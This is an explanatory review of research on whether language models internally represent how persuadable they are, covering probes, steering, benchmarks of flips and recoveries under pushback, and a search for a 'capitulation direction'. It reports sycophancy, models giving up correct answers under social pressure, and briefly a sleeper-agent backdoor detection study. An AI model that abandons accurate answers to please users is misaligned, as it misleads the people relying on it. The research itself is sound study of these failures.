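# Do language models internally represent how persuadable they are?

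## What is a second-order disposition, and what would count as finding one inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers usually describe such a model by its answers, such as which facts it gets right and which opinions it expresses. They can also describe it by how readily it changes those answers when challenged. Suppose two models both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a user tells each of them, without giving a reason, that this looks wrong. One model repeats its answer, while the other apologises and names Sydney. A test that scored only the first answers would give both models the same score.

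They differ in a second-order disposition. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the tendency to name Canberra in reply to the question is a first-order one. A second-order disposition governs how other tendencies or beliefs change. The philosopher C. D. Broad illustrated the distinction in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) with a ring of elastic steel wire. The ring returns to a circle after it is squeezed, which is a first-order "causal characteristic". It loses that elasticity if it is heated and cooled in a certain way, and its liability to this loss is a second-order characteristic.

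Broad added that modern science traces each such property to a structure that lasts as long as the property does, such as the arrangement of the ring's particles, rather than treating the property as an ultimate fact. Researchers can look for such structures in language models too. Every disposition of a model trivially has a basis in its weights, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The narrower claim worth testing is that some identifiable quantity inside the model, which researchers could read and alter, determines how far persuasion moves its answers.

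Persuadability and rigidity are the two ends of this scale. Given the same argument, context or pressure, a persuadable model's answer moves much more than a rigid model's. Neither end is good in itself. When challenged, a model can flip (change a correct answer to a wrong one) or recover (change a wrong answer to a correct one), and a model too rigid to flip may also be too rigid to recover.

One scale may not cover every kind of challenge. A user may offer an argument, meaning a reason or evidence that bears on the question. The prompt may contain a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, with nobody pressing for either answer. Or the user may apply social pressure through displeasure, repetition or an appeal to what everyone else thinks. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) formalises part of this contrast. In its two-turn set-up, a pressure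 message asserts disagreement without new information, while an evidence message supplies something relevant, such as a reference note. Pushback, meaning a user's objection to an answer, can be of either sort. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer after pushback, and sycophancy is the wider habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

In practice, the kinds are hard to tell apart. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports trials that repeatedly pushed eight models towards a particular answer. The models adopted the answer 15.0% of the time when the push was plain repetition, 13.2% when it was an emotional appeal, and 12.9% when it was a fallacious argument. A researcher who had tested only the fallacious arguments might have concluded that bad reasoning persuaded the models, when repetition alone would have moved them at least as often.

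### Reading and altering a model's internal state

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a component that transforms the vector at each position separately.

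A model's activations are the values its internal vectors take on a particular input. Information travels only forwards through the text, so the activations at the end of the model's first answer cannot reflect an objection that arrives afterwards. This helps to distinguish a standing setting from a reaction to the objection.

Much of the research supposes that a property varies along a direction in the space of activations, so that the vector's extent along that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, with good support for some properties and counterexamples for others. The simplest way to obtain a direction is the difference in means:

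d = (average activation in condition A) − (average activation in condition B)

For persuadability, A might contain conversations in which the model gave in and B conversations in which it held firm. The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the model gave in mostly on obscure topics, the direction will also reflect how obscure the topic is. A linear probe is a related method that trains a simple classifier on labelled examples to weight each number in the vector and predict the property.

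Researchers often grade such readings by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. At 0.8, if a random conversation that ends in capitulation were paired with a random one that doesn't, the first would score higher four times out of five.

A detector can score very well without measuring the quantity that drives the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The experimenters averaged activations over prompts in which an assistant answers yes to a question about doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction.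 The AUROC exceeded 99%, even though the contrasting prompts need not be related to the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

A probe's reading can also fail when the examples change. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that other researchers trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only on sentences of the original form.

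To learn whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a direction d to the activations while the model runs, replacing a vector h with h + m·d, where m sets the strength. Ablation removes a component, or removes a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. *MURANO* (2026) describes activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring the change in output. For instance, researchers could record activations under an instruction to stand firm, insert them into a conversation without it, and see whether the model now holds its answer.

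If behaviour survives an ablation, the model may still have been using the ablated information, because a redundant copy elsewhere can take over. A change in behaviour is also ambiguous, since the intervention may have damaged something more general. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results with ablations of random components of the same size, and checking behaviours that should not change.

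### Where an answer starts and how fast it moves

Even a clean causal effect on capitulation leaves an ambiguity. Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and let L be its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). L is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the correct one is ahead. Suppose that a challenge of strength s lowers L in proportion:

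L = L0 − b·s

L0 is the intercept, the log-odds of the model's answer before any challenge, and b is the slope, how far the log-odds fall per unit of challenge strength s. Persuadability in the strict sense is b. If a model has L0 = 2 and b = 3, its log-odds at s = 1 are −1, so it changes its answer. An intervention could make it hold at that strength either by adding 2 to the intercept, which makes the model more confident at the start but just as responsive to challenge, or by halving the slope.

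| Challenge strength | Original (L0 = 2, b = 3) | Higher intercept (L0 = 4, b = 3) | Halved slope (L0 = 2, b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | L = 2 (88% correct) | L = 4 (98%) | L = 2 (88%) |
| s = 1 | L = −1 (27%) | L = 1 (73%) | L = 0.5 (62%) |
| s = 2 | L = −4 (2%) | L = −2 (12%) | L = −1 (27%) |

Both altered models hold at s = 1 and flip at s = 2. The log-odds of one are always twice those of the other, so both cross zero at s = 4/3. If each model always gives its likelier answer, no record of holds and flips on this question can distinguish them. Psychophysicists, who study how perception responds to stimuli, would say that the two models have the same threshold but different sensitivities. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes a perception task in which the fitted sensitivity roughly doubled as the incentives rose, while the threshold stayed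 about the same.

The same problem affects flip rates over many questions. Suppose the slope b is 3 and the intercepts are spread evenly between 0 and 5. At s = 1, the 60% of questions with intercepts below 3 flip. Adding 1.5 to every intercept lowers the flip rate to 30%, and so does halving the slope. A developer who saw only that figure could not tell whether the model had become less persuadable or merely more confident. A stronger challenge distinguishes the two changes here, because at s = 2 the flip rate is 90% after the shift in intercepts and 60% after the change in slope.

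There is some reason to expect that ordinary steering acts on the intercept. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 example answers in keeping with a persona such as narcissism or psychopathy, and steered it with difference-in-means directions for the same personas. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as a sum:

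log-odds = a·m + constant + γ·N^(1−α)

m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples, and the exponent makes each further example count for less. The formula has no term that multiplies m by N, so steering shifts the starting point without changing how much evidence each example adds. Together, steering and the examples determine the point at which behaviour switches. Across five persona datasets, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit.

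Bigelow and colleagues built their directions to represent personas, they fitted averages over many prompts, and the pattern broke down at extreme steering strengths, so their result does not show that no direction can change a slope. It does give the default against which to judge a claimed persuadability direction. Carried over to the earlier notation, with a term added for an effect on the slope, the model under steering becomes:

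L = L0 + a·m − b·(1 + k·m)·s

For an ordinary steering vector, *a* is nonzero and *k* is near zero. A direction that controls responsiveness must have a nonzero *k*, which is easiest to see if the direction doesn't change the answer the model gives when unchallenged.

A model that starts at 95% has little room to rise, and *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) proves that the starting belief puts a ceiling on the slope of a model's forecasts against the amount of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the change in log-odds since the start, which is zero for every model before any evidence comes in. This baseline also needs a control, because models change their answers even when nobody objects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that, after a neutral remark, the average probability that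 an early training checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B abandoned a verdict planted by the experimenters was 0.46.

The line also doesn't have to be straight. In 67% of cases in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), strong evidence that a patient was getting worse produced a proportionally larger revision than matched evidence of improvement, so a single b may not fit both directions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the more capable models in a simulated group discussion were most confident of their position when some of the group opposed it, more so than when nobody did. For such curves, the slope test becomes a broader test of whether an intervention changes the shape of the response or only moves it up and down.

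### Rival explanations and the tests between them

The most ambitious hypothesis is that, before any challenge arrives, the model stores a variable in its residual stream that scales its response to whatever comes next. Training might set the variable's usual value, and an instruction such as "do not back down" might change it for one conversation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a claim of this form about the content of beliefs. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in areas such as screening for kidney disease, and used some of the responses to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, that number ranked the remaining responses well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalisation of AUROC, and adding a second number brought no detectable improvement. The method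 uses only outputs and does not test how models revise their beliefs. Still, a stored variable would be much more plausible if one number similarly predicted how far a model moves under many kinds of challenge.

Alternatively, a model could have a separate mechanism for each behaviour. Deferring to an annoyed user, copying an answer from a document and following an argument might depend on different attention heads and directions, so a model could be easy to persuade in one of these ways but not in another. "Persuadability" would then be a useful label for the group of mechanisms, but nothing in the network would correspond to it.

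The model may instead recompute its responsiveness each time from the text. The question, its own answer and the objection together determine the new answer, much as evidence accumulates in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. The disposition would still be real, just as the ring's liability to lose its elasticity is real, but no single quantity would represent it. A model could also combine the two approaches by computing how firm to be from the opening of a conversation, writing the result into the residual stream and reading it later. For practical purposes, that would count as a stored variable.

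Deciding between these requires a standard for what counts as a representation, and machine learning has no such standard in ordinary usage. *Representation in large language models* (2025) repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the word now covers practically any causal intermediary between input and output. For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein require that the representation be accurate, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subject matters, and used by the model in producing its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. They leave open how a model's beliefs should relate to one another over time. A second-order disposition affects how those beliefs change, so a claim about persuadability needs additional tests.

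First, researchers should be able to decode the quantity, preferably from activations that precede the objection, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising the objection. The probe should predict the size of the movement. A probe that predicts flips may only be detecting the model's initial confidence, because answers with low initial confidence flip more often at any slope. It may also be detecting how much evidence lies behind the belief, a separate property that *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines with coin tosses.

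The quantity should causally affect how far the answer moves. Steering along it, ablating it or patching it in from another run should change that distance, and interventions of the same size along random directions should not. A variable that researchers can read but the model doesn't use might help with monitoring, but it couldn't be used for control.

A direction that researchers derive from one user's displeasure should transfer, without refitting, to questions from other fields and to other kinds of pressure, such as a user simply repeating an objection or claiming that most people share it. This test best distinguishes a stored variable from separate mechanisms. Success on paraphrases of the original prompts would not be enough, as the probes that failed on negated sentences show.

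Intervening on a direction that represents persuadability should change the slope, meaning how much the model's answer shifts as the challenge gets stronger. Testing this requires several strengths of challenge, including none, and reporting log-odds alongside flips. Showing that a direction makes the model capitulate less at a single strength is not enough, even if the effect is large.

Finally, it should treat good evidence and empty pressure differently. This is compatible with the demand for transfer, which applies only across forms of pressure. If evidence and pressure have separate slopes, a useful control would lower the slope for pressure and leave the slope for evidence unchanged. A control that lowered both would still set responsiveness in a crude sense, and finding one would be a discovery. However, turning it down to stop the model from abandoning correct answers when a user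 is irritated would also make it less likely to correct wrong answers when given a good argument.

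## How is a model's readiness to change its mind measured from its answers?

A search for persuadability inside a model needs a score for it from the outside. The simplest scores count changed answers:

flip rate = (correct answers that become wrong) / (all initially correct answers)

recovery rate = (wrong answers that become correct) / (all initially wrong answers)

These rates miss any movement that doesn't change the answer. A model whose confidence drops from 95% to 55% counts as unmoved. Researchers who can read the probabilities a model assigns to its next token can instead measure how much a challenge adds to the suggested answer:

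Δp = p(suggested answer | question, challenge) − p(suggested answer | question)

The confidence a model states in words is a different quantity. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence follows the model's commitment to an answer more closely than it follows the answer's accuracy.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score that covers all possible answers at once. For a context c placed before a question q, it is:

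ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer given that context, and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the contexts under consideration. The score is zero if the context makes no difference and grows as the context pulls the answers away from the average. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The model's susceptibility on the question is the average score over contexts:

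χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two contexts are equally likely. One context leads the model to put 90% probability on the right answer, and the other leads it to put 90% on the wrong one. Each context scores 0.37 nats, so the susceptibility is also 0.37 nats. The scores are equal because the formula doesn't depend on whether the model moved towards the truth or away from it.

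The susceptibility score also combines the intercept and the slope. In the example, each context shifts the log-odds by 2.2 from an even start. If the model had started at 90% for the right answer, shifts of the same size would have moved it to 99% and 50%, and its susceptibility would have been only 0.19 nats. By this measure, a more confident model looks less persuadable even when its slope is the same.

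### Why the measure has to run in both directions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer (its flip rate) and how often it corrects a wrong one (its recovery rate). Both rates are needed because a model that never changes its answer has a perfect flip rate of zero but also a recovery rate of zero. The test uses 1,300 multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects and 946 about safety, each with one correct option. If the model's first answer is correct, it receives arguments for a plausible wrong option. If its first answer is wrong, it receives arguments for the correct one. The persuasion lasts three turns and either uses one of six techniques, including evidence, expert endorsement and appeals to emotion, or just repeats the suggested answer. After each turn,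 the model answers the original question again, but this exchange is left out of the conversation so that it can't influence later turns.

The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives rates after three turns, averaged over all seven approaches.

| Model | Flips, knowledge | Recoveries, knowledge | Flips, safety | Recoveries, safety |
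|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 85% | 44% | 33% |
| Mean of all nine | 79% | 93% | 52% | 54% |

Judged by flips alone, GPT-4o looked robust on safety questions, but it accepted only about a quarter of the corrections. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every correction and almost every error on knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues report in their abstract that GPT-4o's accuracy under misleading persuasion was 27%, which is a share of all the knowledge questions. GPT-4o initially answered only 56% of them correctly, and it kept about half of those answers.

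Tan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Training only on examples that rewarded resistance cut flips on safety questions from 94% to 0.7%, but it also cut recoveries from 72% to 1.2%. Training on a mixture of resisting errors and accepting corrections cut flips to 14% and left recoveries at 70%. The mixture reduced flips much less on knowledge questions, where the model still flipped 74% of the time. Both kinds of training also raised initial accuracy on safety questions from 72% to about 90%, so some of the new resistance may have come from a higher intercept.

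Recoveries may also outnumber flips because a model's wrong answers are often those it was least sure of. To show that a model responds to the quality of an argument, researchers would have to compare answers in which it was initially about equally confident.

### Clinical and legal decisions

Later work varied who was persuading the model. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 308 clinical questions to GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. When a clinician's answer differed from the model's, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% of the time if the clinician was a domain specialist. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2.0% to 12.8%, while Qwen3.7-plus's rose only from 3.1% to 5.8%.

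The effect was larger when the prompt stated that a physician had been right, and the model wrong, in all of the last nine cases.

| Model | Flips | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 4.8% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% | 69.5% |

GPT-4o almost never adopted the physician's answer when the records were reversed. But when the discredited physician gave the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14.3 points lower than with no advice, so the advice drove the model away from the right answer. A score that counts only movement towards the suggestion would wrongly record this as rigidity.

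Giving reasons affected answers more than rank did. When told that it was wrong and given another option, GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its correct answers and fixed 19.6% of its wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised those rates to 31.2% and 93.5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably tell valid explanations from fabricated ones. The gap between 31.2% and 93.5% suggests that GPT-4o could tell them apart to some extent, but the comparison is uneven because GPT-4o wrote the false explanations, while the valid ones came with the question set.

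Judges often face questions with no agreed right answer, so flips and recoveries can't be defined. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, used 15 appeals on which the real judges had split. Four models wrote arguments as advocates, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges, each reading one argument for either side. For a pair of advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, the judge's persuadability is:

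p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

For a pair of advocates, the score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, a score above zero means that the quality of the advocacy affected the verdicts. Averaged over all pairs, the score ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

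A judge can also score low because it can't tell good arguments from bad. To check for this, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties. They also ran a one-sided test, in which the judge first decided the case without arguments and then read an argument for the other side, either alone or as a reply to its earlier decision.

| Judge | Two-advocate score | Verdict changes when order is swapped | Changes after one-sided argument alone | Changes when own decision is also shown |
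|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.103 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 0.125 | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.195 | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest two-advocate scores, but this reflects erratic judging, because it reversed most of its verdicts when the order changed and was swayed by most one-sided arguments. GPT-5.1 had a similar score but was much steadier on the other tests, which is consistent with stable judgments of its own.

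### Overconfident in a choice, oversensitive to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied how a model's earlier answer affects its willingness to change its mind. The model answered a two-option question about the latitude of a city, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the experimenters replaced that answer with "xx". Even when the first answer was hidden from the model, the experimenters could compare both answers and their probabilities. This isn't possible with people, because they remember what they chose.

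Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first choice and in 13.1% when it could. Even without advice, seeing the choice raised its confidence well above the level its accuracy warranted. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying by planting wrong first answers in an easy task, picking the even one of two numbers. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time.

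They then compared the model with an ideal Bayesian observer, which combines its initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy r. If the adviser disagrees, the observer's log-odds become:

L = L₀ − ln[r / (1 − r)]

This observer should switch only if its initial confidence is below r. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question provides no information, so the advice should change nothing. With such an adviser, and with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence exceeded 77%. For advisers with accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Across all accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

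The same model is too reluctant to change its answer in one respect and too quick to doubt it in another, so a single rigidity score can't describe this behaviour. Seeing the answer seems mostly to raise the intercept rather than change the slope. The adviser's stated accuracy had a similar effect on switching when the answer was visible (regression coefficient 11.1) and when it was hidden (12.1), and the difference was not significant. The slope does depend on the direction of the advice, since disagreement affects the model's answer far more than agreement.

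The version Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 reports both biases across a range of models, in reasoning as well as factual tasks. But the attachment to a first answer isn't universal. In the legal trials, GPT-5.1 moved less when its own decision was visible, while the Claude models moved far more. These trials presented the counterargument as a user's reply, so deference to the user may have outweighed any attachment to the earlier decision.

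### Telling a model to be open-minded

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tried to set the slope by instruction. They wrote a belief into an agent's prompt, with a strength v from 1 to 5, and described its revision as:

v′ = v + λ·a

Here *a* is the force of an argument and λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. The prompt instructed agents running on Llama-3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini to adopt one of five levels of open-mindedness. The agents then read a counterargument about a case in professional ethics and reported whether they had changed their belief.

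All three models changed their beliefs more often when instructed to be more open-minded. This happened whether the counterargument had won or lost an earlier debate, so the instruction didn't seem to make the agents more discerning. The models still differed under the same instruction. In group debates at the highest level of open-mindedness, Phi-4 gave up its position in 31% to 47% of cases, depending on the size of the opposing group, while GPT-4o-mini did so in fewer than 1%. Bilgin and colleagues did not measure λ separately from the force of the argument. Their result shows that a prompt can affect how often a model changes its position, but the models may partly have been acting out the word "open-minded".

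### Does persuadability behave like one trait?

If different tests measure the same general readiness to change one's mind, models should rank in roughly the same order on each. The nine models in DuET-PD ranked similarly on knowledge and safety questions, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for flip rates and 0.93 for recovery rates, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Models that flipped more also tended to recover more, with correlations of 0.88 on knowledge and 0.70 on safety. This is good evidence for a common factor, but the factor could be initial confidence, since a confident model resists both errors and corrections.

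The models' order also stays mostly the same across persuasion tactics. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with three small models about controversial claims and checked whether a change of stance lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. Mistral Nemo 12B changed its stance least often under all five tactics, in 42% to 46% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B changed most often under four tactics and was a close second to GPT-4.1 nano under the fifth. However, Llama changed its stance in 87% of baseline trials, which used no tactic. Every tactic lowered Llama's rate and raised the other two models' rates. If persuadability means the additional change that persuasion causes, Llama ranks last instead of first. Jeong and colleagues also found that a model's susceptibility didn't reliably predict how much persuasion altered its behavior on later, unrelated tasks.

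The models' ranking changes more clearly when the source of the pressure changes. In the clinical trials, when three physicians unanimously disagreed without naming an alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 39.8% of its correct answers, Qwen3.7-plus 28.5% and GPT-4o 9.7%. When the disagreement came from a hospital review committee, GPT-4o had the highest rate at 29.6%, followed by Claude at 21.5% and Qwen at 13.2%.

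*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal between persuasion and reading. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when another model used information to persuade it, while the three other models in that test changed 24% to 38%. After doing its own web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7%, the least of six models. The persuasion test covered moral and safety questions and the research test covered politics, so the topic may explain part of the contrast.

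The number of turns also affects the measured flip rate, although there is less evidence on whether it changes how models rank. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs shifted early in a conversation, while their choices when using tools kept shifting over ten rounds. In the clinical study, ten rounds of bare disagreement flipped 22.7% of GPT-4o's correct answers at some point, but many flipped back. Repeatedly naming a wrong option flipped fewer (16.0%) but left the model with lower final accuracy. A flip rate therefore depends on whether it counts answers that flipped at any point or only those still flipped at the end.

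The legal trials provide the hardest test because they put the same cases to almost the same judges in different formats. Eighteen of the 20 set-ups stayed the same throughout, and in the other two a newer version of Gemini 3 Pro replaced the original for the one-sided tests. The two one-sided tests differ only in whether the judge sees its own decision, and the rank correlation between them is 0.58. The two-advocate score correlates at about 0.4 with the test that hides the decision and at about zero with the test that shows it. Some of this mismatch arises because poor judgement of arguments lowers the two-advocate score. An explanation based on a single internal setting for persuadability would still have to account for why showing a model its own decision changes the ranking so much. The steadier ranks in DuET-PD are more compatible with a narrower setting that governs how a model responds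 when a user insists on a particular answer.

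## Is there a single direction for giving in to pushback?

The simplest internal setting for how a model responds to an insistent user would be a single direction in the residual stream. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating one direction stopped chat models from refusing requests. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a similar direction behind capitulation in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found none that was usable. Two months later, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) extended the search to eight models with up to 14 billion parameters and found a usable direction in the three largest.

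In each trial, the model answers a trivia question from memory, the user objects, and the model answers again. The user may express plain doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), claim to be an expert, complain that the answer is upsetting, or report that everyone else disagrees. The user never gives a reason for the objection, although it might be rational to give a claim of expertise some weight.

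The first study used 300 questions and one wording of each type of objection, so its results could have depended on the exact words. The second used 568 questions and five wordings of each type, and every model received the same wording for the same question. Aamir and Bin Adil fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer each second reply settled on. Besides flips, recoveries and holds (correct answers that the model keeps), it recorded abandonments, in which the model withdraws its answer without giving another.

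### Building and checking the direction

Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after the objection and just before the second answer. To keep the difficulty of the questions out of the direction, they used only questions on which a model flipped under some objections and held under others, and averaged the differences within each question:

d = (1/Q) · Σ_q [(average activation for flips on q) − (average activation for holds on q)]

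Q is the number of such questions, which ranged from 17 to 84 in the second study.

Activation vectors have so many dimensions that a direction fitted to a few dozen trials can separate almost any labelling of them. In a pilot with 52 trials, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the trials used to build it, but only 0.53 on new questions, which is close to guessing. For their main results, Aamir and Bin Adil left out all trials of one question, built the direction from the rest, scored the omitted trials, and repeated this for each question.

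They also shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and reran the whole procedure each time. To pass, a direction had to beat the shuffled average by two standard deviations and reach an AUROC of at least 0.70. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to distinguish prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored 1.000 in every model. This task is easy because the text itself differs, so the control shows that the procedure works but not that it would detect a faint signal.

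In the first study, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.548 for Llama-3.2-1B. The second study gave these results:

| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | no |
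| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | yes |

No model below 7 billion parameters passed, though all but the smallest scored higher than they did with shuffled labels. The Qwen scores rise sharply between 3B and 7B, while the Llama scores rise gradually. Meta made the two smaller Llama models by pruning the 8B model and training them on its outputs, so they are not independent evidence about size. The score may be lower at 14B because that model changed its answer least often, which left only 61 usable questions.

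### Removing the direction

Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the direction at every layer and tested the models on questions not used to build it. In Qwen2.5-7B, flips fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, or 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Abandonments did not rise, so the model was keeping more of its answers rather than evading the question. Flips rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed the test. Both results were indistinguishable from no change.

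Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction matters causally if it is well above the 0.70 threshold. Three models are weak support for that rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so it includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil also did not report ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B for comparison. Even if the Qwen2.5-7B result holds, almost three quarters of the flips remain, so this direction is at most one contributor to capitulation in that model.

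### Why a significant probe can be causally idle

The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly outperformed its shuffled-label baseline, which shows that it carries some information about whether the model will flip, though that information may be slight. If the scores for flips and holds both followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.632 would put their averages only about half a standard deviation apart, and an AUROC of 0.778 would put them about 1.1 standard deviations apart.

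The model may also not use the information to decide whether to flip. If a model tends to apologise when it is about to flip, a direction that tracks the coming apology would predict flips, but removing it might change only whether the model apologises. Models can often concede without changing their answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to an objection with a concession but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

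The second study's design allows a similar confusion. The study used each type of objection only once per question, so when the model flipped on a question in one case and held in another, the objections were always of different types. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain doubt caused more flips than emotional appeals, so a direction that only detected emotional language would have outperformed the shuffled labels. One sign of this problem is that 57% of the attention heads in that model's first layer appeared to predict flips, although heads that early have done too little processing to register whether the model is about to give in.

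As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil built a separate direction for each type of objection. Every pair of directions pointed at least somewhat the same way, which is evidence that they don't just detect the wording of the objections. However, the cosines between them in Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.10 to 0.50 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), which is weak agreement if a single direction is supposed to govern every kind of pushback.

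Even when a model does use a property, the direction that detects it best may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which helps detection. When λ is very large, the result is the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best detection direction was.

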